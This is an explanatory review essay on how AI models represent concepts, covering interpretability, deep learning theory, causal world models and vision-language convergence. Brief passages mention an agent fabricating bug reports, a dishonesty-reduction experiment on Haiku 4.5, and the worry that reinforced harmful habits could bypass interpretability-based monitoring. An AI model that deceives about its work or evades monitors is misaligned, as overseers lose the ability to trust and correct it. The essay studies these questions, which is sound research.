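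Swapping the middle step, the animal, took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then computes the number of legs. If the "spider" direction simply contained some "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the model's internal "France" with "China" in the same way, using prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The model gave the right answer for China each time. One internal item can therefore serve several questions, which is much of what Constantin thought a concept had to do. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It failed mostly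 where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space.

The J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in a layer's numbers, but some tasks depend heavily on it. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Removing the strongest J-space directions reduced accuracy on questions with a hidden step to near zero, while the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

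These results make it hard to argue that networks contain only percepts, or that nothing inside them can be read. But they don't answer Constantin's harder question, because the method produces a list of words without showing how they relate. Finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the model has connected the legs to the spider, and a statement like "All men are mortal" consists almost entirely of such relations. A network may represent these relations in a way the method misses, but this experiment doesn't show that it does.

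The method can also only name concepts that are a single token, so "prompt injection" (text planted to hijack a model) shows up as two separate words. The researchers can't make sense of some readings, and they can read little in the first third of the layers. They also don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space. The most serious gap for safety is that well-practised behaviour seems to bypass the J-space, as the Spanish continuation did. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a harmful habit could do the same if training had reinforced it enough, so they don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be sufficient.

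Most of these results come from a company studying its own models, so outside checks are valuable. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tried to reproduce them on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He reports reproducing the core claims, though some effects were weaker. His team couldn't reproduce the results on rhyme planning and multi-step arithmetic, perhaps because the model was less capable or the team made a mistake. On factual questions with a hidden step, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the step, so the test couldn't show that this model was reasoning in stages. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy.

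Nanda also explains that the method mostly reveals the variables a model is using and little about the procedure that computes them, much as a programmer might see the values in a running program without seeing its code. He expects it to be good at suggesting explanations for a model's strange behaviour but less good at confirming them. Asking the model to explain itself is no substitute. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who contributed to the same commentary, cite earlier work in which a language model's account of how it had added two numbers bore little relation to how it had done so.

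Even partial understanding can have practical uses. If a model reasons with the words it is ready to say, changing what it would say might change what it does. Gurnee's team trained Haiku 4.5 to give a principled answer whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it, without interrupting, on reports about software bugs that an agent had fabricated. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the fabrication as real. When they removed the model's internal directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly", the score rose to 0.22. Nanda liked the experiment but pointed out that other theories of how models work could have inspired it just as well.

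### What deep learning theory explains

Interpretability researchers examine one trained network at a time, while deep learning theorists look for laws that hold across many. Simon and colleagues describe five areas of progress in deep learning theory.

- Theorists have fully solved some simplified networks, including deep *linear* networks, which leave out the step that sets negative sums to zero.
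- They have worked out what happens in extreme cases, such as infinitely wide layers, and used the results to understand ordinary networks.
- They have found simple empirical laws. The best known are scaling laws, which predict how far the penalty will fall as developers add data and computing.
- They can explain the effects of some settings that engineers used to find by trial and error, so a developer can tune a small network and carry certain settings over to a large one.
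- They have found behaviour that recurs across very different networks, which suggests that it has a general cause.

Most of this concerns totals and averages. A scaling law can predict a future model's penalty quite accurately, but not whether the model will be able to plan a cyberattack or will deceive its users. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues liken AI development to industrial chemistry, where engineers control the ingredients and conditions to get the product they want, but they point out that AI developers don't know in advance exactly what properties and capabilities their product will have. Simon and colleagues are optimists, as their title shows, yet they call present understanding "primitive" and say that theory plays little part in everyday practice. They hope that their field will become the physics of deep learning and interpretability its biology. At present, neither field has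 a way to certify what a large model will do in a situation that nobody has tested.

### Technology has often come first

One reply is that engineers have rarely waited for a theory before building. Simon and colleagues cite steam engines, which helped inspire thermodynamics, and aeroplanes, whose builders relied on trial and error and watching nature before aerodynamics matured. On this view, deep learning is at a normal early stage, and an explanation of why it works will follow.

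The reply works well against Constantin's 2017 argument. If people could build engines without thermodynamics, they may be able to build intelligence without a theory of concepts. But Yudkowsky and Soares already think that capability can come before understanding, so the same examples support their premise. They dispute whether people could recover from the failures and learn from them. A boiler explosion killed people nearby and taught engineers about boilers. If a failure of advanced AI were large enough, people might be unable to apply the lesson.

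The comparison also overstates present knowledge of AI. The builder of a steam engine lacked a theory of heat but had put every valve and piston in place and knew what each was for. Nobody placed the "spider" direction in Claude, so researchers had to discover it afterwards, with a method that finds only some of what is there.

However, AI researchers, unlike the early steam engineers, can copy a network exactly, record everything that happens inside it and repeat an experiment as often as they like, so understanding could catch up faster than it did with steam. Soares doubts that this would be enough, because learning how a system works is also likely to show researchers how to make it more powerful. Simon and colleagues' aims for their theory give his worry some support, because they include both firmer foundations for safety work and better performance from the same data and computing.

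## The case for building explicit causal models of the world

Some researchers want to give machines a world model whose parts stand for things and whose links stand for causes, instead of training a network and then working out what it has learned. People could inspect such a model more easily than a trained network, but the main argument for it is that it would help a machine choose actions. A machine can predict very accurately and still choose badly, because what usually accompanies an action can differ from what the action causes.

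### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about the world into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates with examples. *Seeing* concerns inferring one fact from another, such as a disease from a symptom. *Doing* concerns the effects of actions, such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. *Imagining* concerns what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Ordinary training on examples, with or without labels, belongs to the level of seeing.

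A hypothetical hospital shows how much the observed association between a treatment and recovery can differ from the treatment's effect. The hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. Among severe patients, 50% recover with treatment and 30% without it. Among mild patients, 90% recover with treatment and 80% without it.

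| | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 | 100 | 30 |
| Mild | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

A system trained to predict whether patients recover, using only whether they were treated, would correctly give treated patients a lower chance, even though the treatment helps both severe and mild cases. Treated patients do worse because doctors gave the treatment mostly to severe cases.

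A *structural causal model* separates the effect of the treatment from the doctors' habits. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) defines it as a graph together with a set of equations, one for each variable:

Vⱼ = fⱼ(PAⱼ, Uⱼ)

Here PAⱼ stands for the direct causes of Vⱼ, which are the variables with arrows pointing to it in the graph. Uⱼ stands for everything outside the model that also affects it, and the definition takes these outside influences to be independent of one another. The hospital needs three equations:

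- severity = f₁(U₁)
- treatment = f₂(severity, U₂)
- recovery = f₃(severity, treatment, U₃)

Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting a variable from outside, which overrides its natural causes, as *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains. In the hospital, do(treatment = yes) means deleting the equation for treatment, putting "yes" in its place and leaving the other equations alone. Severity then has no influence on who gets treated, so half of the treated patients are severe and half are mild:

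- treat everyone: 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.70
- treat no one: 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.55

The observed figures come from the same recovery rates with different weights:

- treated: 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.58
- untreated: 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.70

Treatment therefore raises the recovery rate by 15 percentage points, although treated patients recover 12 points less often.

More records of the same kind wouldn't show whether the hospital should treat patients. Suppose the column marked "severe" recorded a complication that the treatment tends to cause. Every number in the table could stay the same, but treating everyone would give 58% and treating no one 70%, so the hospital should stop treating patients. To choose between these readings, somebody has to know whether severity came before treatment, or run a trial that assigns treatment at random.

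Imagining what would have happened otherwise requires still more information. Suppose a severe patient went untreated and didn't recover, and we want to know whether treatment would have saved her. In one version of the model, U₃ is a random number between 0 and 1, and a patient recovers if her number is below the recovery rate for her severity and treatment. Severe patients recover 30% of the time without treatment and 50% with it, so her number was at least 0.3, and treatment would have saved her if it was below 0.5. The chance of that is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. In another version, a patient's luck with treatment is unrelated to her luck without it, and the chance is 50%. A trial can't distinguish the two versions, because both predict the same recovery rates for each group.

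The example shows that a machine needs causal information to choose actions, but not that it needs a graph. It can learn effects directly if it can run its own trials, and it can learn much of what doctors have found by reading medical textbooks. Whether networks trained on text turn such reading into a causal model is an empirical question. Pearl's method also requires somebody to choose the variables first. It takes "severity" as given, whereas Constantin worried about how a machine would form such a concept from raw data.

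### What people bring to a new problem

Cognitive scientists want causal models for a different reason, because people seem to use them to learn quickly. Brenden Lake, the senior author of the head-camera study, made this case with Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They argued that machines should build models that explain the world as well as recognise patterns in it, and listed some ingredients that help people do this.

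One ingredient is a basic grasp of physics and psychology. Infants expect objects to keep existing when out of sight and not to pass through walls. They also treat people as having goals. A child with these expectations doesn't have to learn from scratch that a ball behind a sofa is still there, or why a dog is running towards the ball.

People also build new ideas from familiar parts. Someone who sees an unfamiliar handwritten character once can usually recognise it again, copy it, break it into strokes and invent others in the same style. This depends on *learning to learn*, which means that earlier learning makes later learning faster. A person who has written many characters already knows what strokes look like and how they tend to join.

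Lake and his co-authors compared people with a deep network on the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. The network practised for about 924 hours and the human player for about two. People can take on a new goal immediately, such as getting the lowest possible score or touching each ice floe exactly once, whereas the network would have needed retraining.

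Researchers at DeepMind replied in the same journal that they agreed about the ingredients, including the need for models, but wanted machines to acquire their own models with as little human engineering as possible. Later work gave this position some support. In 2021 Ye and colleagues reported that their system EfficientZero had a median score slightly above the human benchmark after two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. It learned a world model and searched through it, without built-in concepts of objects or physics. This result strengthens the case for having a model, but it also suggests less need for people to specify what the model contains.

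### Writing a world model as a program

A program can serve as a world model if it takes the current state and an action and computes the next state. Anyone can read it or change one rule without disturbing the others. They can also set a variable by hand and run the program forward, much as Pearl's do(X = x) requires.

To learn such a program, a system has to work backwards from what it has seen. *Language and Experience* (2025) treats this as weighing rival theories. The probability of a theory T is proportional to

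P(T) × P(E | T) × P(L | T)

where P(T) is how plausible the theory was beforehand, P(E | T) is how well it predicts the learner's experience, and P(L | T) is how well it fits what other people have said. Imagine a game character that touches a white skull and dies. "Skulls kill" and "white things kill" both predict this, but only "skulls kill" survives if the character then touches a white ladder unharmed.

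The difficulty is the number of possible programs. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025), which Tenenbaum and Gershman co-wrote, points out that trying them all could take too much computation. Language models have made the search much more practical, because a model trained on vast amounts of code can propose a few sensible programs to test.

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, used a language model in this way to learn Atari games from less than a minute of play. Earlier systems asked for one program describing a whole game. PoE-World instead asks for hundreds of small ones, each covering one causal law, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". It combines their predictions by multiplying them:

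p(next state | history) ∝ ∏ᵢ pᵢ(next state | history)^θᵢ

The exponent θᵢ is the weight of program i. Suppose a character's horizontal speed can only be −2, 0 or 2. A good program gives −2 a probability of 90% and the other speeds 5% each, while a faulty one gives 0 a probability of 90% and the others 5% each. With equal weights, the combined model gives −2 and 0 a probability of about 49% each. PoE-World adjusts the weights to fit the recorded frames. If the faulty program's weight falls to 0.1 and the good one's stays at 1, the probability of −2 rises to about 89%. PoE-World deletes programs whose weights fall too low, and repeats the process as more frames come in.

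PoE-World's best result was on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards are so rare that most learning methods never find one. Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave it a demonstration that earned no points. PoE-World then used the programs it had learned to plan, and collected the first key, worth 100 points, in 5 of 9 attempts. It collected the key in 4 of 9 attempts on a rearranged version of the game, with no new demonstration. A standard reinforcement learning method scored nothing on either version after 20 million steps.

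The results on Pong were weaker. PoE-World did better than the other methods that had little data, but it still lost by about 12 points on average, while reinforcement learning won by 17 after its 20 million steps. PoE-World learned how objects behave, but a separate detector found the objects for it. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to repair the detector by hand for each game, so they couldn't test PoE-World on the full range of Atari games.

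A later system tackled that part too. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and even the goal. OPINE-World uses a language model to turn the pixels into objects and keeps three records:

- notes in ordinary language, which can hold half-formed guesses about the objects and the rules
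- a count of what each action has done to each type of object
- a Python program that predicts the next state and whether it brings a reward

After each action, the system compares the program's prediction with what happened. If they differ, the language model rewrites the program so that it reproduces the recorded history. If they agree, a planner uses the program to search for a sequence of actions that reaches the supposed goal.

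The counts help when the system has no promising plan. If pressing a tile sometimes turns it red and sometimes does nothing, and the game contains no randomness, the outcome must depend on something the program ignores. The system looks for that missing variable by choosing actions that might reveal it. The hospital has the same problem, but the player has the important advantage of being able to experiment.

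ARC-AGI-3 scores a system by comparing the number of actions it needs with the number people needed the first time they played the game. OPINE-World finished 20 of the 25 public games and raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 1.5% to 78.4%. The full system also added memory, tools and a planner, so this gain doesn't isolate the effect of the world model. When Courtis and colleagues removed only the counts, the score fell by about 20 points, which is a better guide to that effect.

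### Predicting in a network's own terms

Yann LeCun also thinks intelligent machines need world models, but he doesn't want people or language models to write them. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, discusses a system that would learn its model mostly from video. LeCun calls what it learns "a causal model: state, action, next state".

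LeCun starts from the claim that predicting video is much harder than predicting text. A language model's vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. In a film of a dog chasing a ball through a park, most of the pixels belong to grass and leaves, whose exact movements are unpredictable and don't matter. LeCun compares ignoring these details to the way physicists predict a gas's pressure from its temperature and volume, without tracking the position of every molecule.

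His proposed design, a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), has two main parts. An encoder turns each frame into a representation. A predictor takes the representation of the present frame, together with an action if there is one, and estimates the representation of the next frame. Training reduces the difference between this estimate and the encoder's representation of the actual next frame. Since the network doesn't have to reconstruct the picture, the encoder can leave out details like the grass.

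The encoder could also leave out everything by giving every frame the same representation. The predictor would then always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. LeCun calls this collapse, and preventing it is the main difficulty in training these networks.

To plan, the system uses the predictor to try out sequences of actions and looks for one that ends close to a desired state. LeCun says a pure language model does nothing like this, because it produces one token after another without searching for the best answer. He accepts that systems that generate many answers and select among them do search, but he considers this search primitive because it is over words rather than abstract states.

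In Pearl's causal graph, a person names the variables and draws the arrows, whereas in a JEPA, training determines what the numbers stand for, and no individual number need correspond to severity or to a dog. With a JEPA, people don't have to choose the variables in advance, but they can't check whether a particular arrow is right.

LeCun's proposal also leaves open whether the model is causal in Pearl's sense. Suppose his system learned from the hospital's records, with treatment as the action and recovery as the next state. If the records omitted severity, the predictor would learn that 58% of treated patients recover, compared with 70% of untreated patients, and a planner using it would withhold the treatment. Including actions in the data is enough only if whoever chose them wasn't responding to something the system can't see. A robot that picks its own actions largely avoids this problem,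 but one that learns from recordings of human operators may not.

Assran and colleagues tested the approach on robots in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), while LeCun was still at Meta. They trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, then added a predictor trained on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. Given a picture of the goal, the system could plan movements for arms in two laboratories that hadn't supplied any training data. It picked up an object and put it somewhere else in 65% to 80% of attempts. For these longer tasks, the researchers also supplied pictures of intermediate steps, and the results depended on where they put the camera. The experiment shows that planning in a learned representation can work on real robots over short stretches, with some human help.

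LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs. The company raised $1.03 billion at a pre-investment valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it was starting with fundamental research and wouldn't have a product within months. He also predicted that other companies would soon call their systems world models to raise money. LeCun hasn't given a definite date for AMI's first world model, according to The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. Some investors share his view, but their funding isn't evidence that the design will outperform language models.

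### Marcus and the hybrid proposal

The psychologist Gary Marcus wanted to combine learning with explicit structure well before language models could write programs. His *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) listed ten limits of the networks of the time. Those networks needed too much data, transferred poorly to new situations, had no natural way to represent parts within parts, and couldn't distinguish causes from correlations. Marcus proposed keeping deep learning as part of hybrid systems, in which networks handle perception and *symbols* handle abstract reasoning. A symbol here is like the x in the algebraic rule "x + 0 = x", which applies to every number, including ones the system has never encountered.

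Some of Marcus's 2018 list is now out of date. Language models transfer to new tasks far better than the networks he was describing, mostly because of more data and computing. But Marcus now presents recent progress as support for hybrids. In a July 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he argued that leading models do better on hard problems when they can write and run code, and that running code is symbol manipulation.

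He is right that an ordinary program does exact, rule-based work that networks often do unreliably. But these systems only partly vindicate him. In many of them, a trained network determines when to write a program and what to put in it. Much of the structure therefore comes from learning at scale, and developers didn't have to work out in advance how people reason. Someone who expects scaling to succeed can describe the same systems as networks that have learned to use a computer.

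### Does built-in structure lose to scale?

The usual objection to all of these proposals is based on the limits of earlier hand-built world models. Models such as SHRDLU's worked for blocks on a table but couldn't cope with more realistic settings. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had rejected them altogether, saying that "the world is its own best model", according to Quanta Magazine. Sutton's examples of hand-built knowledge losing out fit the same pattern. On this view, larger networks are likely to overtake systems that researchers build with causal structure today.

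The objection is strong against models that people write by hand. It is much weaker against a system that writes its own models, because such a system improves when its language model does. Such a system may even fit Sutton's advice to build in only search and learning. Searching with an explicit model can also get better results from the same language model. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes a language model that was given the rules of Connect Four and wrote them as a program. A standard search method using that program beat the same language model, playing directly, by 29 games to 1. However, the rules of Connect Four are short and exact, and the language model didn't have to discover them.

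An experiment on ARC-AGI-3 tested more directly whether structure still helps as networks improve. In May 2026, Rodionov reported in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* that an agent which wrote, checked and simplified a Python model of each game finished 15 of the 25 public games. Two months later, in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov tested which parts of that design mattered. One version of the agent only had to keep written notes about how the game worked. Another also had to maintain a program that modelled the game. The fullest version also had to simplify the program repeatedly and check that it reproduced every recorded observation exactly. The scores below are averages over the 25 games, out of 100.

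| Model and reasoning effort | Notes only | Notes and program | Program simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 74.8 |

Using a stronger model or allowing more reasoning helped every version, often by more than changing the design did. Requiring the agent to write a program but not to check it lowered the score in three of the four settings. The agent that checked its program always scored highest, but it used roughly two to three times as much computation as the agent that only kept notes. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the notes-only agent finished every level in 41% fewer actions than people had needed. The agent that checked its program still scored slightly higher, at 98.8 against 96.0.

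This is fairly good evidence that a capable network doesn't need anyone to impose an executable model on it, at least for games of this size. But each version played each game only once, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games were public, so the games may have been in their training data. Rodionov also didn't test a network without an explicit model. Even the simplest agent had to keep a description of how its world worked, and it could write and run Python at any time. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that researchers must prescribe the model's form, but it is little evidence against Marcus's claim that symbols help or Lake's claim that a learner needs a model.

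The best remaining argument for a checked, explicit model is robustness. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan until researchers blocked 1% of the streets, after which it did very badly. A consistent street map would have let it find detours. It is unclear whether explicit models can provide that robustness outside small worlds. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language-based agents, notes that programs can be verified and reused but have to be written separately for each environment, while learned models can be highly faithful but are hard to verify. Small worlds such as ARC-AGI-3 games also show the result of every action immediately and let the player try again, whereas in a hospital results come slowly, some variables can't be observed, and doctors can't restart a patient's treatment from the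 same state.

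## Whether vision and language networks arrive at the same representation

Even if nobody builds a world model into a network, the network may form one from its data. A network that learns from photographs and one that learns from text both learn from records of the same world, so they might form similar models of it. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is already happening, and that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data and training task developers use. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. Photographs and text correspond to the shadows, and the world they record corresponds to the objects.

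If vision and language networks do arrive at the same representation, the choice of training data matters less than it seems, and a model trained only on text could eventually learn most of what it would have learned from images. That would strengthen the argument that predicting text well leads to understanding the world. If they don't, there may be some things a model can learn only from images and others it can learn only from text.

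### Why networks might converge

Huh and his co-authors give three reasons to expect convergence.

1. *More tasks.* Fewer representations are good enough for ten tasks than for two. A network that only has to name animals might get by with their fur patterns, but one that also has to judge their size and predict their movements has fewer options.
2. *More capacity.* If there is a best representation, a large network is more likely to get close to it. Two small networks may settle on different poor approximations.
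3. *A bias to simplicity.* A large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training tends to find simple ones. Huh and colleagues think this tendency grows with size, which would narrow the choice further.

The last two reasons support convergence on an accurate representation of reality less strongly than they seem to. Singular learning theory suggests that learning can favour a crude solution over an accurate one because the crude one is simpler, so networks that share this bias could converge on the same mistake.

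Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world, where every event has exactly one photograph and exactly one description. The network in the proof learns to tell observations that occur close together from observations picked at random. Under mild conditions, the best such network makes the similarity of two observations a and b equal, apart from a constant, to

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

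where P(a) and P(b) are how often each occurs and P(a, b) is how often they occur together. Suppose a dog is present 10% of the time and a ball 5% of the time. If they were unrelated, they would coincide 0.5% of the time. If they in fact coincide 2% of the time, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is about 1.4. Since every photograph has one matching description, the words "dog" and "ball" have the same frequencies as the things, so a network that learns from text also arrives at 1.4.

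Colours are a real example. Huh's team derived one layout of colours from which ones tend to occur together in small photographs, and another from how language models represent colour words. Both layouts roughly matched the one people perceive. But most data don't come in perfect pairs. The team points out that it is hard to see how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", or how words could convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. They expect networks to agree only as far as their data contain the same information.

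### Counting shared neighbours

AlexNet and GPT-3 represent their inputs as lists of different lengths, so nobody can compare the two number by number. Researchers instead take a set of captioned pictures, give the pictures to one network and the captions to the other, and check whether both networks place the same items close together. The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* for item i is

sᵢ = |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

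where A(i) is the set of the k items closest to i in the first network, B(i) is the same for the second network, and the top line counts the items in both sets. The overall score is the average over all items. It is 1 if the networks agree about every neighbour and 0 if they agree about none.

Suppose there are five captioned photographs, of a dog, a wolf, a cat, a sofa and a car, and k is 2. The vision network might place the dog closest to the wolf and the cat, while the language network places it closest to the cat and the sofa, because all three appear in writing about homes. The two networks share one of the dog's two neighbours, so the dog scores 0.5. If the other four items score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the average is also 0.5. Picking neighbours at random would give the same score on average, because each item has only four candidates for two places. For n items, the chance level is k/(n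 − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision networks, those that did well on a wide range of tasks had more similar representations than those that did badly. They then compared language models with vision networks, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the same examples were close together in its representation and in those of the vision networks. In a separate test, longer, more detailed captions also increased the agreement.

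But the highest score was only 0.16, which means the networks shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

### Fifteen million pictures

Much of that agreement depends on the small number of pictures used. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the original 1,024 items but searched for each item's neighbours in much larger collections. They compared DINOv2, a vision network that learns from pictures without labels or captions, with the language model OpenLLaMA.

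| Collection searched | Score with 10 neighbours | Score with 1 neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million pairs | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Vision and language networks look more similar when they are compared on a small collection of pictures. If the collection contains only one other car, that car will probably be the nearest neighbour of a given car in both networks. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbours can be different but still sensible, because the vision network can match the car to one photographed from the same angle, while the language network matches it to one whose caption names the same model.

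Some fall in the score is unsurprising, since ten items are a far smaller share of 15 million than of 1,024. Agreement actually rises from about 14 times the chance level to about 12,000 times, so the networks clearly have something in common. But the hypothesis is that their representations are becoming the same, and identical representations would score 1 in a collection of any size. Koepke and colleagues also enlarged the collection for pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models, and agreement within those pairs fell far less. So the difficulty of the larger test doesn't explain why agreement between vision and language networks fell so much.

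The score did hold steady when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection. In a collection of 15 million, this means comparing the 150,000 nearest pictures, which tests whether the networks agree about broad categories. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the original experiment was also measuring agreement about broad categories. Koepke and colleagues found the same pattern when they matched text with video and with sound, though only in collections of up to 100,000.

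Milano and Nolfi (2026) report much higher scores in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*. They trained a network to carry out instructions such as "pick up the blue key" in a simple simulated world, so it learned to represent the instructions only by learning to act. These representations shared 70% to 73% of their 15 nearest neighbours with those of several language models. It is interesting that learning to act produced a similar arrangement, but the small set of instructions helps to explain the high scores. There were only 108 instructions, so 15 neighbours were about 14% of the set. The instructions also combined just six verb phrases, three objects and six colours, which limits the ways a network could sensibly group them.

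### Stronger language models

The hypothesis also predicts that the representations of vision and language models will keep growing more alike as the models improve. Koepke and colleagues reproduced the original trend on 1,024 image-text pairs, comparing each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two representations. With a million pairs, the trend disappeared when they still compared ten neighbours, but returned when they compared the nearest 1%. In better language models, the broad categories were more like those in vision models, but the closest matches were not.

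Koepke and colleagues then repeated the original test on 1,024 pairs with 55 language models, many of them newer. Agreement levelled off as the models' scores rose on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than guessing the newer models' average. The upward trend partly continued on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction. The vision network stayed fixed while the language models improved, so it may have limited agreement, although the same levelling off appeared with four sizes of DINOv2. Nobody has yet run the test with vision and language networks improving together.

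The scoring method may explain part of the low agreement. Pictures and captions can each have many good matches, but the standard test accepts only one. When Koepke and colleagues added up to 12 generated pictures for each caption, the score fell, because a picture's nearest neighbours were now often other pictures for the same caption. The networks hadn't changed, so the fall came from how the test measures agreement.

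### Similarity from size and design

Another measure, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), compares two tables of how similar every item is to every other, and gives a score of 1 if the tables match apart from their scale. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA scores can rise merely because the networks are bigger.

Width is one reason unrelated networks can look similar. In a space with many more dimensions than items, even random points are nearly at right angles to one another. Each item then resembles itself and hardly anything else, so two tables of similarities between random points look alike. Some of the networks in the original comparison had eight times as many dimensions as there were pictures. Depth also matters, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best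 match. Comparing a 24-layer network with a 40-layer one this way gives 960 chances for a good match by luck.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, then repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles they find the score τ that unrelated data exceed only about 5% of the time. If the real score is s, the corrected score is

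(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.30 with a τ of 0.20 becomes 0.125.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, using 1,024 pictures. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. As language models became more able, their representations therefore became more similar to those of vision networks in which items were close together, though not in how far apart they were. The researchers propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, in which networks converge only on which items are near each other.

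They call this agreement "local", but they used ten neighbours among about a thousand pictures, and Koepke's experiment shows that this is a broad neighbourhood. The two results are consistent if the agreement that remains after the correction is about categories.

Shuffling the captions removes similarity due to chance, but it can't remove similarity due to the networks' design. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, while the same models with random weights averaged 0.864. The untrained models also scored higher when similarity was measured by counting shared neighbours (0.592, against 0.435 for the trained models), so width can't be the whole explanation.

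The untrained networks had learned nothing, so they probably agreed because they read the same problems and had similar designs. Almost any network of that design, trained or not, will probably represent two problems similarly if they share many words. Training then gives each network its own ways of processing the text, which can make the networks less alike even as they all improve. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence of shared knowledge unless the researchers also report the score for untrained networks.

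This is a bigger problem for comparisons between language models than for comparisons between vision and language, which Usama and Chang didn't test. A picture and its caption have no raw data in common, so an untrained vision network and an untrained language network are unlikely to put pictures and their captions in the same order.

Usama and Chang found other signs that similar representations needn't mean similar reasoning. Similarity between trained models was 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly, but only 0.274 in later layers. The models seemed to represent the problems similarly and then compute their answers differently. They were also slightly more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems most of them solved (0.830). If agreement came from an accurate model of reality, we would expect the opposite.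 Mathematics showed the opposite, at 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones, perhaps because there are few correct ways to do a calculation. Usama and Chang conclude that their results limit the hypothesis without refuting it.

### Agreement about directions

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, looked for matching directions between items in the representations of 25 vision networks and 19 language models. These directions can match even when the items' positions differ, just as two maps of a city can put the station in different places on the page but show the same direction from it to the town hall.

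They reduced each pair of networks to the same number of dimensions, evened out the spread in each direction, and rotated one space to fit the other as closely as possible, allowing a mirror image but no stretching. They fitted the rotation on some items and tested it on others. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two networks' representations of item i after this step, the measure is

cos(aᵢ − aⱼ, bᵢ − bⱼ)

which is 1 if the step from item j to item i points the same way in both networks. They tested individual captioned photographs, and also categories such as "dog", each represented by the average of its members.

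| Networks compared | Individual items | Category averages |
|---|---|---|
| Two vision networks | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Two language models | 0.73 | 0.91 |
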